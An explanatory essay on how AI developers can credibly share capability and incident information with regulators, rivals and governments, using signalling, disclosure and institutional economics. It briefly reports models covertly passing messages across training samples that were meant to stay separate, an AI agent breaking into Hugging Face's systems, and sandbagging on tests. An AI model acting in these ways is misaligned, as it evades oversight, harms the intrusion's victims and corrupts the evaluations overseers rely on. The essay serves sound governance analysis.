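# Credible information sharing between AI developers, regulators and rivals, and the role of institutions

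## What AI developers know, who needs to know it, and why their word is not enough

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, when developers connect them to tools such as a web browser or a command line, work through long tasks as "agents" with little human direction. A developer trains and tests each model in private before releasing it, so for a time nearly everything known about the model is known only inside that company.

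Credible information sharing means getting some of that knowledge to people outside the company (regulators, competing developers, other governments) in a form they have reason to believe. Other industries have had to solve versions of the same problem. Drug makers, for instance, must give their trial results to a regulator before they can sell a medicine. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

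### Capabilities and incidents

Capability information covers what a developer's models can do, including any dangerous abilities, and the state of its unreleased models. Much of it consists of test results. For example, a developer might find that a new model scores far higher than the previous one on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should publish such scores for the models they use in-house, because a jump would be an early sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Companies sometimes disclose what these systems can do. Before releasing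 its Mythos model, Anthropic published the model's benchmark results and reported a large improvement in its ability to attack computer systems.

Information about safeguards also belongs here, because safeguards determine how much of a model's ability a given user can reach. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. A company's claim that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks can therefore be true only of the product, and not of the version its engineers use every day.

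Incident information covers incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it, and near misses, which could have become incidents but did not. It usually comes from a log, the record of each command an agent ran and each file it opened or sent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes how OpenAI found models using an internal software repository as a message board, swapping requests and answers across training samples that the company had meant to keep apart. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen this. If a filter had blocked the messages before any arrived, the same log would have recorded a near miss.

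### Who needs it, and to decide what

A regulator has to decide whether to let a model go ahead, ask for more tests or step in, and most of the difficulty is in the timing. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system or one that can automate AI research. For that, they need information about capabilities early. Regulators also need information about incidents to tell whether the safeguards they have already accepted are working. *The Closing Window* treats mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware as the minimum.

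A competing developer wants to know whether its own model has the weakness that a rival has just found, and whether it can be careful without falling behind. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that companies and countries cut corners partly because they fear others are doing so, and that believable evidence that others are taking precautions would let them slow down.

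Foreign governments face a similar choice, with higher stakes and no legal power to demand information. They must judge whether another country's AI programme threatens them, and decide whether to match it, negotiate or leave it alone. If a military promises to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, its adversary needs some reason beyond the promise itself to rely on it when planning.

People and companies harmed by an AI system need more specific information, and they need it more urgently. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face found the intrusion, contained it and told the public before OpenAI established that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. A victim has to decide which passwords to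 revoke and whom to warn, and it could learn this far sooner from the developer's logs than from its own investigation.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts these needs into three goals of reporting. The first is risk awareness, so that developers, officials and independent experts learn when and how these systems fail. The second is better industry practice, because developers can copy what works and a company that expects scrutiny has more reason to spend money on safety. The third is regulatory visibility, so that policymakers see enough of the technology to choose sensible targets for their rules. The paper gives the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models at all, as an example of what happens without that visibility.

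Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments see how a company trains its models and with how much computing power. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all get information on risks, incidents and safeguards, but a developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. The researchers concede that safety information is hard to separate from information about capabilities, since a technique for making a model behave is both a safety measure and part of what makes the model good. Their scheme is a proposal, and several of them worked at Google DeepMind. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that several jurisdictions had set up transparency and incident-reporting frameworks, but judged their usefulness in practice still uncertain.

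### Private information, and two ways to mislead with it

AI developers have a great deal of what economists call private information, meaning information that one party has and the other cannot observe. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders cannot learn these things by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

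Outsiders can learn about a released product because users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that a model which never leaves the company provides none of this information, and that this can leave a regulator with a circular problem. To show that the law covers a model, officials need to know how large it is and what the company does with it, but they often have no power to demand those facts until they have shown that the law covers the model.

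What a company does with its private information depends on the audience, and it has reasons to understate danger to a regulator. Kolt and colleagues say the obstacles to reporting include bad publicity, lawsuits and the possibility that competitors will keep quiet about the same problem. A company can understate danger without lying. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about a model rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or sign off early, so that a release can go out on time.

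Developers have an incentive to overstate to investors what their AI can do. Overstating a company's AI capabilities is called *AI washing*, by analogy with greenwashing, the overstating of environmental records. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) traces both practices to technical claims that outsiders struggle to check. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that suppliers can also exaggerate by presenting favorable benchmarks and saying little about limitations.

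A high score on a test of automating AI research looks like progress to an investor and a hazard to a regulator, so a company gains by describing it differently to each. With competitors, its incentives are mixed. Boasting may discourage them or attract their staff, but Charnock and colleagues list early news of a new training run among the things a company would rather keep from competitors. Much of what developers say in these settings is cheap talk (claims that are easy to make and that nobody can check) rather than verifiable disclosure (evidence that a company can withhold but cannot fake without detection).

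### When the developer does not know either

Even honest developers can mislead others, because they cannot reliably measure their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap and gives several reasons for it. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by shortcuts. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under test than elsewhere, which is called sandbagging. A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one study, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still did about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a developer who accurately reported their scores would have misled readers about how reliable they were.

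OpenAI attributed its six incidents partly to weak security controls and partly to models that had advanced faster than it expected. That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but the evaluation gap makes it plausible.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Information Flow* (2024) observes that developers often do not know how customers use their systems and may make inaccurate claims for that reason. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that firms selling public agencies products built on another company's model also lacked information. They said they were often unable rather than unwilling to answer questions about the underlying model, because its maker had not told them.

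A developer may also not have tested for a danger, in which case it can truthfully report that it knows of none. Kolt and colleagues worry that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage some companies from testing rigorously.

Anyone who receives a developer's report has to judge its credibility and its quality separately. A report is credible if the company believes what it says and has disclosed what it knows. Its quality depends on whether the information is accurate, complete, comparable with what other companies report, and timely enough to act on. A company can honestly report the results of a multiple-choice exam that measures the wrong thing, and its honesty will not fix the exam. Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which Brundage mentions as a warning, was a failure of credibility. The laboratory instruments measured correctly, but the company had programmed its cars to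 run cleaner when they detected a test, so better instruments would not have solved the problem. Timeliness is especially difficult in AI because systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Five jobs for an institution

An institution here means a lasting set of rules through which parties deal with each other, or a body that applies those rules. Examples include a reporting law, a government testing office and an industry association. To see what institutions can do for an exchange of information, suppose a fictional developer, Alder, tests its newest unreleased model on forty simulated break-ins into company networks. The model succeeds at nineteen, while Alder's current public model succeeded at two. Alder owes its regulator a safety report this month, and it is also raising money.

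An institution can make Alder's claim checkable. An outside evaluator with access to the model could rerun the forty break-ins and count the results. The evaluator would need to be sure it was testing the same model, since Brundage worries that a laboratory might, among other deceptions, carefully choose which model its auditors see.

A regulator can punish false reports. If Alder reports "five" when its logs show nineteen, it could be fined or lose its licence. Kolt and colleagues would extend sanctions to negligent misreporting, which would give companies a reason to keep decent internal records as well as to avoid lying. These penalties depend heavily on checking, because a fine won't deter a company that expects no one to see its logs.

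An institution can protect developers that share information. If reporting "nineteen" automatically froze the project, Alder's managers might order fewer tests next time. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, says the worst scenario is companies hiding weaknesses for fear that a report will trigger punishment or a shutdown. His view, given in an interview for *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), is an experienced adviser's judgment, not a measured effect. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use information reported in good faith to punish the reporter. It need not cover false reports, so it can coexist with fines for lying, but a company may still hesitate to confide in the office that can fine it. An institution can also protect trade secrets.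 Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, competitors would read about the hazard but not about the model's design, data or training methods.

The value of common definitions may be underrated. A score of nineteen out of forty means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the model had, whether it got hints and whether its safeguards were on. A second developer with easier tasks might report thirty even though its model is less dangerous. Incidents need common definitions too. If Alder's model goes outside the limits of an exercise and reaches a real company's server, somebody must have decided beforehand whether that counts as an incident, a near miss or a flaw in the test. Existing law does not settle this well. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU's rules but that future incidents may not be.

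Finally, an institution can pass lessons on. A competitor about to finish a similar model could test it on the forty break-ins before release, instead of discovering afterwards that it can carry them out. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors who work with several companies to notice patterns that no single company can see. The institution would need to be careful about which details it shares, because a full account of how the model got in would also help criminals. But there is a case for sharing the test as well as the score, because someone at another company may notice that Alder's forty tasks were too easy or poorly chosen.

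## What makes a developer's claim believable

Alder, the fictional developer whose unreleased model broke into nineteen of forty simulated networks, has a reason to report a smaller number to its regulator. Even if Alder reports the right number, the regulator can't easily tell, because a dishonest developer would sound just as sincere. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and sellers of goods, and have found several conditions under which a listener can rely on someone who would gain by misleading them.

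### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk, meaning statements made without proof or any direct penalty for lying. In their model, the speaker knows a fact that the listener doesn't, the listener acts on what the speaker says, and the two want somewhat different actions.

Suppose a regulator gives each developer a degree of freedom between 0 and 100, and wants it to equal the true safety score of the developer's model. One developer, Alder, wants 10 points more than its model's score. If the regulator believed exact figures, Alder would add 10 to the score it reported. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, Alder would start adding 20, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

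Vaguer claims can still be believable. Suppose the regulator takes "low" to mean a score between 0 and 30 and "high" to mean one between 30 and 100, and responds with the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. If Alder's true score is 25, it would like a response of 35. Since 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is, Alder does best by truthfully saying "low". At a score of 30 it would be indifferent between "low" and "high", and above 30 it would truthfully say "high".

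The further apart Alder's and the regulator's interests are, the fewer grades of safety Alder can credibly report. With a gap of 2 points it can report five grades, with 5 points three, and with 10 points only two. At 25 points or more, the regulator learns nothing from anything Alder says. Investors also learn nothing if Alder simply wants them to think as highly of its model as possible, because it would then make the same claim whatever its results were.

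Without evidence, "our model poses a low risk" may be the most precise claim a developer can make credibly, so a vague statement is not always evasive. A regulator who demands an exact figure without asking for evidence may only get one that exaggerates the model's safety.

### Signals that a liar would not pay for

A costly signal is an action that only an honest or capable party would find worthwhile. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who cannot observe an applicant's ability. Spence showed that a degree could reveal ability even if students learned nothing useful, provided that able students found it easier to earn. The degree has to be worth earning for able applicants but not for the others.

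A developer could offer a bounty to show that its safeguards are strong. Suppose it offers $1 million to the first person who gets its released model to help with a cyberattack. If its safeguards are strong, there might be a 5% chance of paying out, for an expected cost of $50,000. If they are weak, the chance might be 90% and the expected cost $900,000. If customers' trust is worth $500,000 to a developer, only one with strong safeguards will make the offer. But if that trust is worth $2 million, developers with weak safeguards will offer the bounty too, and customers will learn nothing from it.

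Frontier developers have difficulty making their safety claims believable because the more a company gains from looking safe, the more it has to give up to send a convincing signal. The sacrifice also has to be greater for a dishonest company than for an honest one. An advertising campaign about safety costs a careless company as much as a careful one, so it shows only that the company has money.

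### Fines for lying

A regulator can also deter lies by punishing them afterward. In the simplest model, a fine deters a company when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the company gains from the lie. If reporting "five" instead of "nineteen" is worth $50 million to Alder, and the regulator would catch the lie one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. If the regulator would catch it half the time, the penalty only has to exceed $100 million. The penalty can include lost customers as well as the fine, but it can't take more than the company has.

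Honest companies are sometimes punished too, which weakens deterrence. Suppose Alder truthfully reports nineteen. An inspector might rerun the test, get twenty-four because of chance variation, and accuse Alder of lying. Only the extra risk that comes with lying deters Alder. If liars face a 10% chance of punishment and honest companies a 4% chance, lying adds only 6 percentage points of risk, and the penalty would have to rise to about $833 million to deter it. More reliable tests can therefore improve honesty even if the regulator doesn't raise its fines.

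A penalty for false statements leaves another option open, which is to say nothing.

### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that silence need not help a company with something to hide. Their argument applies only to verifiable disclosure. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual rule for such evidence, which is that a statement must be true but need not be complete. With a score of 70, Alder could prove its exact score or prove only that it scored at least 40, but it could not prove that it scored 80.

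Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors value each developer at the score they believe it has. If nobody discloses, investors value everyone at the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing its score. Once they do, the silent developers have scores between 0 and 50, and investors value them at 25. Those above 25 then gain by publishing too, which lowers investors' valuation of the rest to 12.5, and so on. This process, which economists call *unraveling*, ends with everyone disclosing except perhaps a developer with a score of 0, which gains nothing by publishing.

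The argument assumes that developers lose nothing by disclosing. Suppose instead that publishing a score reveals trade secrets worth 20 points to the developer. If everyone below some score *t* stays silent, investors value silent developers at *t*/2. A developer with score *t* gets *t* − 20 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent, so it is indifferent when *t* = 40. Developers below 40 stay silent, and investors value them at 20. In general, the threshold is twice the loss from disclosure, so if the loss is 50 points or more, nobody discloses, including the safest developer.

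A developer can also withhold a bad result more easily when investors don't know whether it has run the test. Suppose disclosure is free again, but one developer in five has never run the test, and investors cannot tell an untested model from a bad result. By the same reasoning, the threshold for disclosure is then about 31, because developers with poor scores can hide among those that have none. If half have never run the test, the threshold rises to about 41. A developer with doubts about its model therefore has a reason not to test it, and a regulator has a reason to require both the test and disclosure of the result.

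Developers may also withhold information when the listener has only a few possible responses. In the example above, investors pay a little more for each extra point, so every developer wants to stand out from those just below it. Titova and Zhang point out that this incentive can disappear when the listener makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a regulator licenses any model that it expects to score at least 60, and every developer with a score of 20 or more proves only that it scored "at least 20". Those scores average 60, so the regulator licenses all of them. A developer with a score of 95 gets its licence anyway and has no reason to prove more. The regulator has licensed many models that it would have rejected had it known their scores. It could avoid this by refusing to license any developer that will not show an exact score.

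### Why so many stay silent

In most markets, sellers disclose much less than Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on why, and also covers whether certifiers report accurately. Collecting and publishing information may be expensive, and buyers may already know it or not understand it. Sellers may also have strategic reasons. For example, they may avoid measuring quality so that nobody can later demand the results.

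*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) adds two more strategic reasons, from later work, for a company to withhold information. A company may withhold good results because publishing them would make it harder to explain its silence when later results are worse. A drug maker may avoid discussing health risks for fear of lawsuits, which can lead it to withhold good news too. Both reasons seem to fit AI developers well, since they release new models every few months, each with new results.

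Jin and colleagues tested whether unraveling would happen if they removed all these obstacles. They recruited 212 students at New York University and paired them anonymously for 45 rounds, with new partners and randomly assigned roles each time. In each round, a computer showed the "sender" a whole number from 1 to 5, with every number equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The "receiver" then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Reporting was free, and everyone knew the rules.

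If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw no report. Senders actually reported a 5 or a 4 more than 97% of the time and a 3 about 89% of the time, but they reported a 2 only 41% of the time and a 1 only 6%. When senders stayed silent, the true number averaged 1.58, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.02. About 18% of these guesses were 3, which is what someone would guess if they thought silence meant nothing. Given how receivers guessed, a sender with a 2 lost almost nothing by hiding it. A repeat of the experiment with 120 people at Harvard Business School's laboratory produced similar results.

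The receivers' error was about 0.44 on a five-point scale, or 11 points on a 0-to-100 scale. If investors overrated silent developers by that much, the disclosure threshold would rise from 0 to 22 in the example with free disclosure, and from 40 to 62 in the example where disclosure costs 20 points. Overrating silent developers therefore has the same effect on disclosure as an extra cost, but it might be easier to fix.

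Jin and colleagues tested several ways to encourage disclosure in an experiment where senders could report or hide a number and receivers had to guess it. Participants moved towards full disclosure when they learned the true number after every round, but few real buyers get feedback like that. Telling receivers the average of the reported numbers made no difference. Showing them how often senders had reported and hidden each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more. Compiling similar figures for AI would require access to unpublished results. A regulator that received every developer's scores in confidence could do it without naming anyone.

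A student experiment with average earnings of about $25 is limited evidence about regulators, who are specialists and deal with the same companies repeatedly. I expect regulators to be more suspicious of silence than the students were, but they also rely on public and political opinion, and voters are more like the students.

Restaurants provide evidence from a real market. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene inspection grade, from A to D, posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to a posting. Restaurants were generally less likely to disclose worse results, but among those with an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that had only just earned it.

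Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is countersignaling, in which a restaurant shows confidence by not bothering to prove that it is clean. If so, customers cannot safely treat silence as bad news, because the silent restaurants include some of the cleanest as well as the dirtiest. A famous AI developer might also decide that its reputation is enough and disclose nothing, which would make a careless developer's silence look less suspicious.

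### How much AI companies publish

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best long-running record of voluntary disclosure in AI. They ask 100 questions about each company's main model, such as how much computing power went into training it, and award a point for each adequate public answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third and latest edition and compares it with the first two.

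| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

It is hard to say how much of the rise and fall in scores is real. The questions stayed the same in 2024, but companies could publish new answers in their reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 questions. Much of the improvement came because companies were asked for the information. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so some of the 17-point drop reflects the tougher standard.

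Participation is better evidence that companies became less open. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Stanford CRFM project's own website, reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was too busy. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

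IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. This differs from unraveling, in which each company would try to stand out from the one just below it.

One of the 100 questions, on train-test overlap, comes close to a direct test of the theory. Train-test overlap is the extent to which a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, and heavy overlap makes a high score much less informative. If customers assumed the worst about companies that said nothing, the company with the least overlap would publish its figure, and others would follow. But none of the 13 companies discloses its overlap adequately. They may not have measured it, they may fear that the answer would reveal too much about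 their training data, or few customers may ask. The Index cannot show which of these reasons explains the lack of disclosure.

A company earns the point for answering a question even if the answer is discouraging, so a high score is also not a sign of good conduct. Wan and colleagues even award points to companies that say they lack a piece of information and name whoever has it. The Index covers only public information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information in private, so a regulator may know much more than these scores suggest.

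A legal duty to disclose doesn't necessarily end the silence either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026, a few months before the EU could start fining companies for non-compliance, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Smaller groups had, and four of the five summaries it assessed passed, including those of Hugging Face and Swiss AI. Smaller groups can evidently afford to write the summary, so the larger companies' reasons probably have more to do with what it would reveal. Until the EU could impose fines, the penalty in the deterrence condition was close to zero.

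### Promises that are hard to break

A company's claims about its future conduct are harder to verify than claims about its models, because the evidence does not exist yet. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and sharing information about risks, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

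Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, then searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they met each one. The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%.

The results on individual criteria fit the theory better than the average score does. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. OpenAI failed the criterion on reporting limitations despite its high overall score. All 16 belonged to some forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that only seven belonged to one that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion on sharing non-public information with the government, because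 they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Joining a forum is easy, while opening a model to government testers means that outsiders might find something wrong with it.

Bounties, the costly signal from the earlier example, were also among the commitments. Eight of the companies scored zero on that one.

These scores could be too low, since a company might keep a promise without publishing the proof. This applies especially to protecting model weights (the numerical files that make up a trained model). Eleven companies scored zero on this, but publishing every precaution would help thieves. The scores could also be too high, because some companies got credit for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they make neither. Wang and colleagues also cannot say whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already ran a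 bounty programme in 2022 would have scored the same as one that started its programme because of the promise.

Many frontier developers have since written longer promises, called safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting measures their competitors had already put in writing.

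Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and most companies used the weaker kind of wording for important decisions such as whether to pause development. This is partly why Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure.

Vague wording fails the deterrence condition because it makes the chance of detection almost zero, since no event would count as breaking the promise. A company that says it "aims to" test its models has kept its word if it tries and fails, or arguably if it tries half-heartedly. Legal penalties might make developers' wording vaguer. California can now fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to remove any sentence that they could clearly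 violate.

Still, some vagueness is reasonable, since developers cannot know exactly what a future model will need. The grades also cover only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers graded.

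Companies can also change a voluntary promise once it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments. Some revisions may be sensible, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies often gave no explanation that would let an outsider judge whether they were. For example, xAI's draft framework named specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and in August it published the final framework without those thresholds.

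## What an institution adds: records, common measures and go-betweens

Outsiders learned that xAI had dropped its capability thresholds when researchers compared the company's draft framework with the final one. Nobody had the job of making that comparison. Developers, customers and regulators can each keep records on one another, but an institution can keep one shared record for all of them and maintain it after the people involved change jobs.

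The best-known account of what such bodies do comes from international relations. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane asked why self-interested states build institutions when no world government can make them keep their agreements. He based his answer on an idea from economics, that two parties can miss a deal that would benefit both because negotiating it costs too much or because one knows things the other doesn't.

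An institution makes agreements easier because its members settle the rules once. If six developers each wanted to exchange safety reports with all the others, they would need 15 separate agreements, and ten developers would need 45. A shared body needs one set of rules. It also supplies information, since its staff can collect the same figures from every member. Reputation matters more too, because the same members deal with each other on many issues. If one breaks a promise on tariffs, the others may not trust it on fishing rights. Keohane argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that members will want to keep a body that supplies good information, even after the powerful state that helped found it has declined.

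### The judge and his book

Keohane's argument leaves open how a record alone could keep anyone honest. Milgrom, North and Weingast worked this out in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990) for medieval merchants who traded over long distances, beyond the reach of any court.

In the model, two merchants who deal honestly each earn 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns *α*, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Merchants who frequently deal with each other have a reason to be honest, because a cheated partner can retaliate. Honesty can also survive among merchants who rarely meet the same person twice, if everyone hears who has cheated and punishes the cheat on the victim's behalf. If merchants never meet the same person twice and don't hear who has cheated, everyone cheats.

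Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps a book. Each trade goes like this:

1. Each merchant can pay the judge a fee, *Q*, to learn whether the other has an unpaid award against him.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who has been cheated can complain, at a cost of *C*, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
4. The judge, who never makes mistakes in the basic model, awards the victim an amount *J*.
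5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Moving money or goods may cost him more than the victim receives, so his own cost is *f(J)*.
6. If he refuses, the judge writes it in the book, and nobody deals honestly with him again until he has paid.

The merchants will follow these rules if three conditions hold. The award must cost the cheat at least what he gained by cheating, so *f(J)* ≥ *α* − 1. The victim must get back at least what the complaint cost, so *J* ≥ *C*. Paying the award must cost the cheat no more than losing all his future trade, so *f(J)* ≤ (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Here *δ* is the value of the next trade relative to the present one, and it is close to 1 when merchants trade often.

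Suppose an honest trade earns each merchant 3 coins and the judge's fee is 1 coin. Cheating brings in 21 coins, and a complaint costs 9. Half the value of what a cheat hands over is lost in the transfer, so an award of 9 coins costs him 18. Each merchant values his next trade at 90% of the present one. These figures come from the most demanding case that Milgrom and colleagues list, with the coin amounts tripled.

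A merchant who cheats and then pays keeps 21 − 18 = 3 coins, the same as if he had been honest. His victim spends 9 coins on the complaint and recovers 9. If the cheat refuses to pay, he saves 18 coins but loses 2 coins on every later trade, which are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18 coins today. The arrangement therefore works, but only just. If merchants traded less often and valued the next trade at only 80% of the present one, their future trade would be worth 8 coins, and a cheat would leave rather than pay 18. The judge could lower the award to 4, which would cost the cheat 8, but then cheating would be profitable.

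When the arrangement works, nobody cheats and nobody complains, so the only expense is the fee. The book needs to contain very little, since a merchant only has to know whether his partner has failed to pay an award. Only merchants who paid the fee can complain. Without this rule, each merchant would skip the fee and rely on others to check, and cheats would go unpunished.

Judges can be dishonest. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to record a false debt unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. If the merchant expects that paying once will bring more demands, he may do better to refuse and skip the trade, and the judge then gets neither the bribe nor his fee. This protection fails in the example above, because a merchant could pay a bribe of 1 coin, cheat his partner and leave with 19 coins, while refusing would leave him with future trade worth 18. Milgrom and colleagues thought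 it would be harder still to stop a guilty merchant from paying the judge to hide an unpaid award.

Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Their finding doesn't affect the model's mathematics, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that a record can replace government enforcement.

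### A register of concealed failures

A register of AI developers could work similarly. Before signing a contract with Alder, a hospital group would pay a small fee to ask whether Alder had an unresolved finding against it for concealing a failure. If Alder's model later failed in a way Alder had known about and hidden, the hospital group would complain to the register, which would investigate and could order Alder to pay compensation and publish what it knew. If Alder complied, the register would mark the finding as resolved. Otherwise the finding would stay unresolved, and customers would avoid Alder.

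This design is attractive because it punishes developers for hiding failures rather than for having them. It also reveals almost nothing to customers about how a model works, so it puts few trade secrets at risk.

The comparison between medieval trade and AI is weakest on detecting cheating. A medieval merchant who opened a bale of bad wool knew that somebody had cheated him, but a hospital may never learn that a developer knew about a fault. If victims discovered only one case in three, the award in the example would have to cost the cheat 54 coins to deter him, but he would leave rather than pay more than 18.

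Exclusion is also much harder with few sellers. In the model, a trader loses nothing by refusing to deal honestly with a listed merchant, who would cheat him anyway. But a listed AI developer might still sell the best AI model, and a customer who boycotted it would have to use a worse one. If half of Alder's customers ignored the list, Alder would lose only half its future trade by refusing to pay. In the example that is 9 coins, which is too little to make it pay an award that would cost it 18. A boycott may be hardest for governments whose own agencies depend on the company.

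Separate registers would weaken the threat further. Milgrom and colleagues note that a smaller fair risked attracting merchants who would cheat there once and then return to Champagne, where they were still in good standing. Similarly, a developer listed in one country could keep selling in another unless the two countries shared their lists.

Courts can seize a company's money without organising a boycott, and most frontier developers have plenty of assets they can reach. Within a country, a register would therefore probably do more good by helping regulators and buyers decide whom to check than by replacing fines. Between countries, no court has authority over both sides, so a register would have to rely on exclusion.

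### When to believe a go-between

Unlike the judge in the model, who finds out for himself who cheated, many institutions know only what their members tell them. *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) studies mediators who carry messages between two hostile countries and have no other source of information. Each country wants to seem readier to fight than it is, because that wins concessions, so it has as much reason to bluff to the mediator as to its opponent. Fey and Ramsay proved that the two countries could achieve anything by talking directly that they could achieve through such a mediator. They also reanalysed disputes from 1937 to 1985 and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

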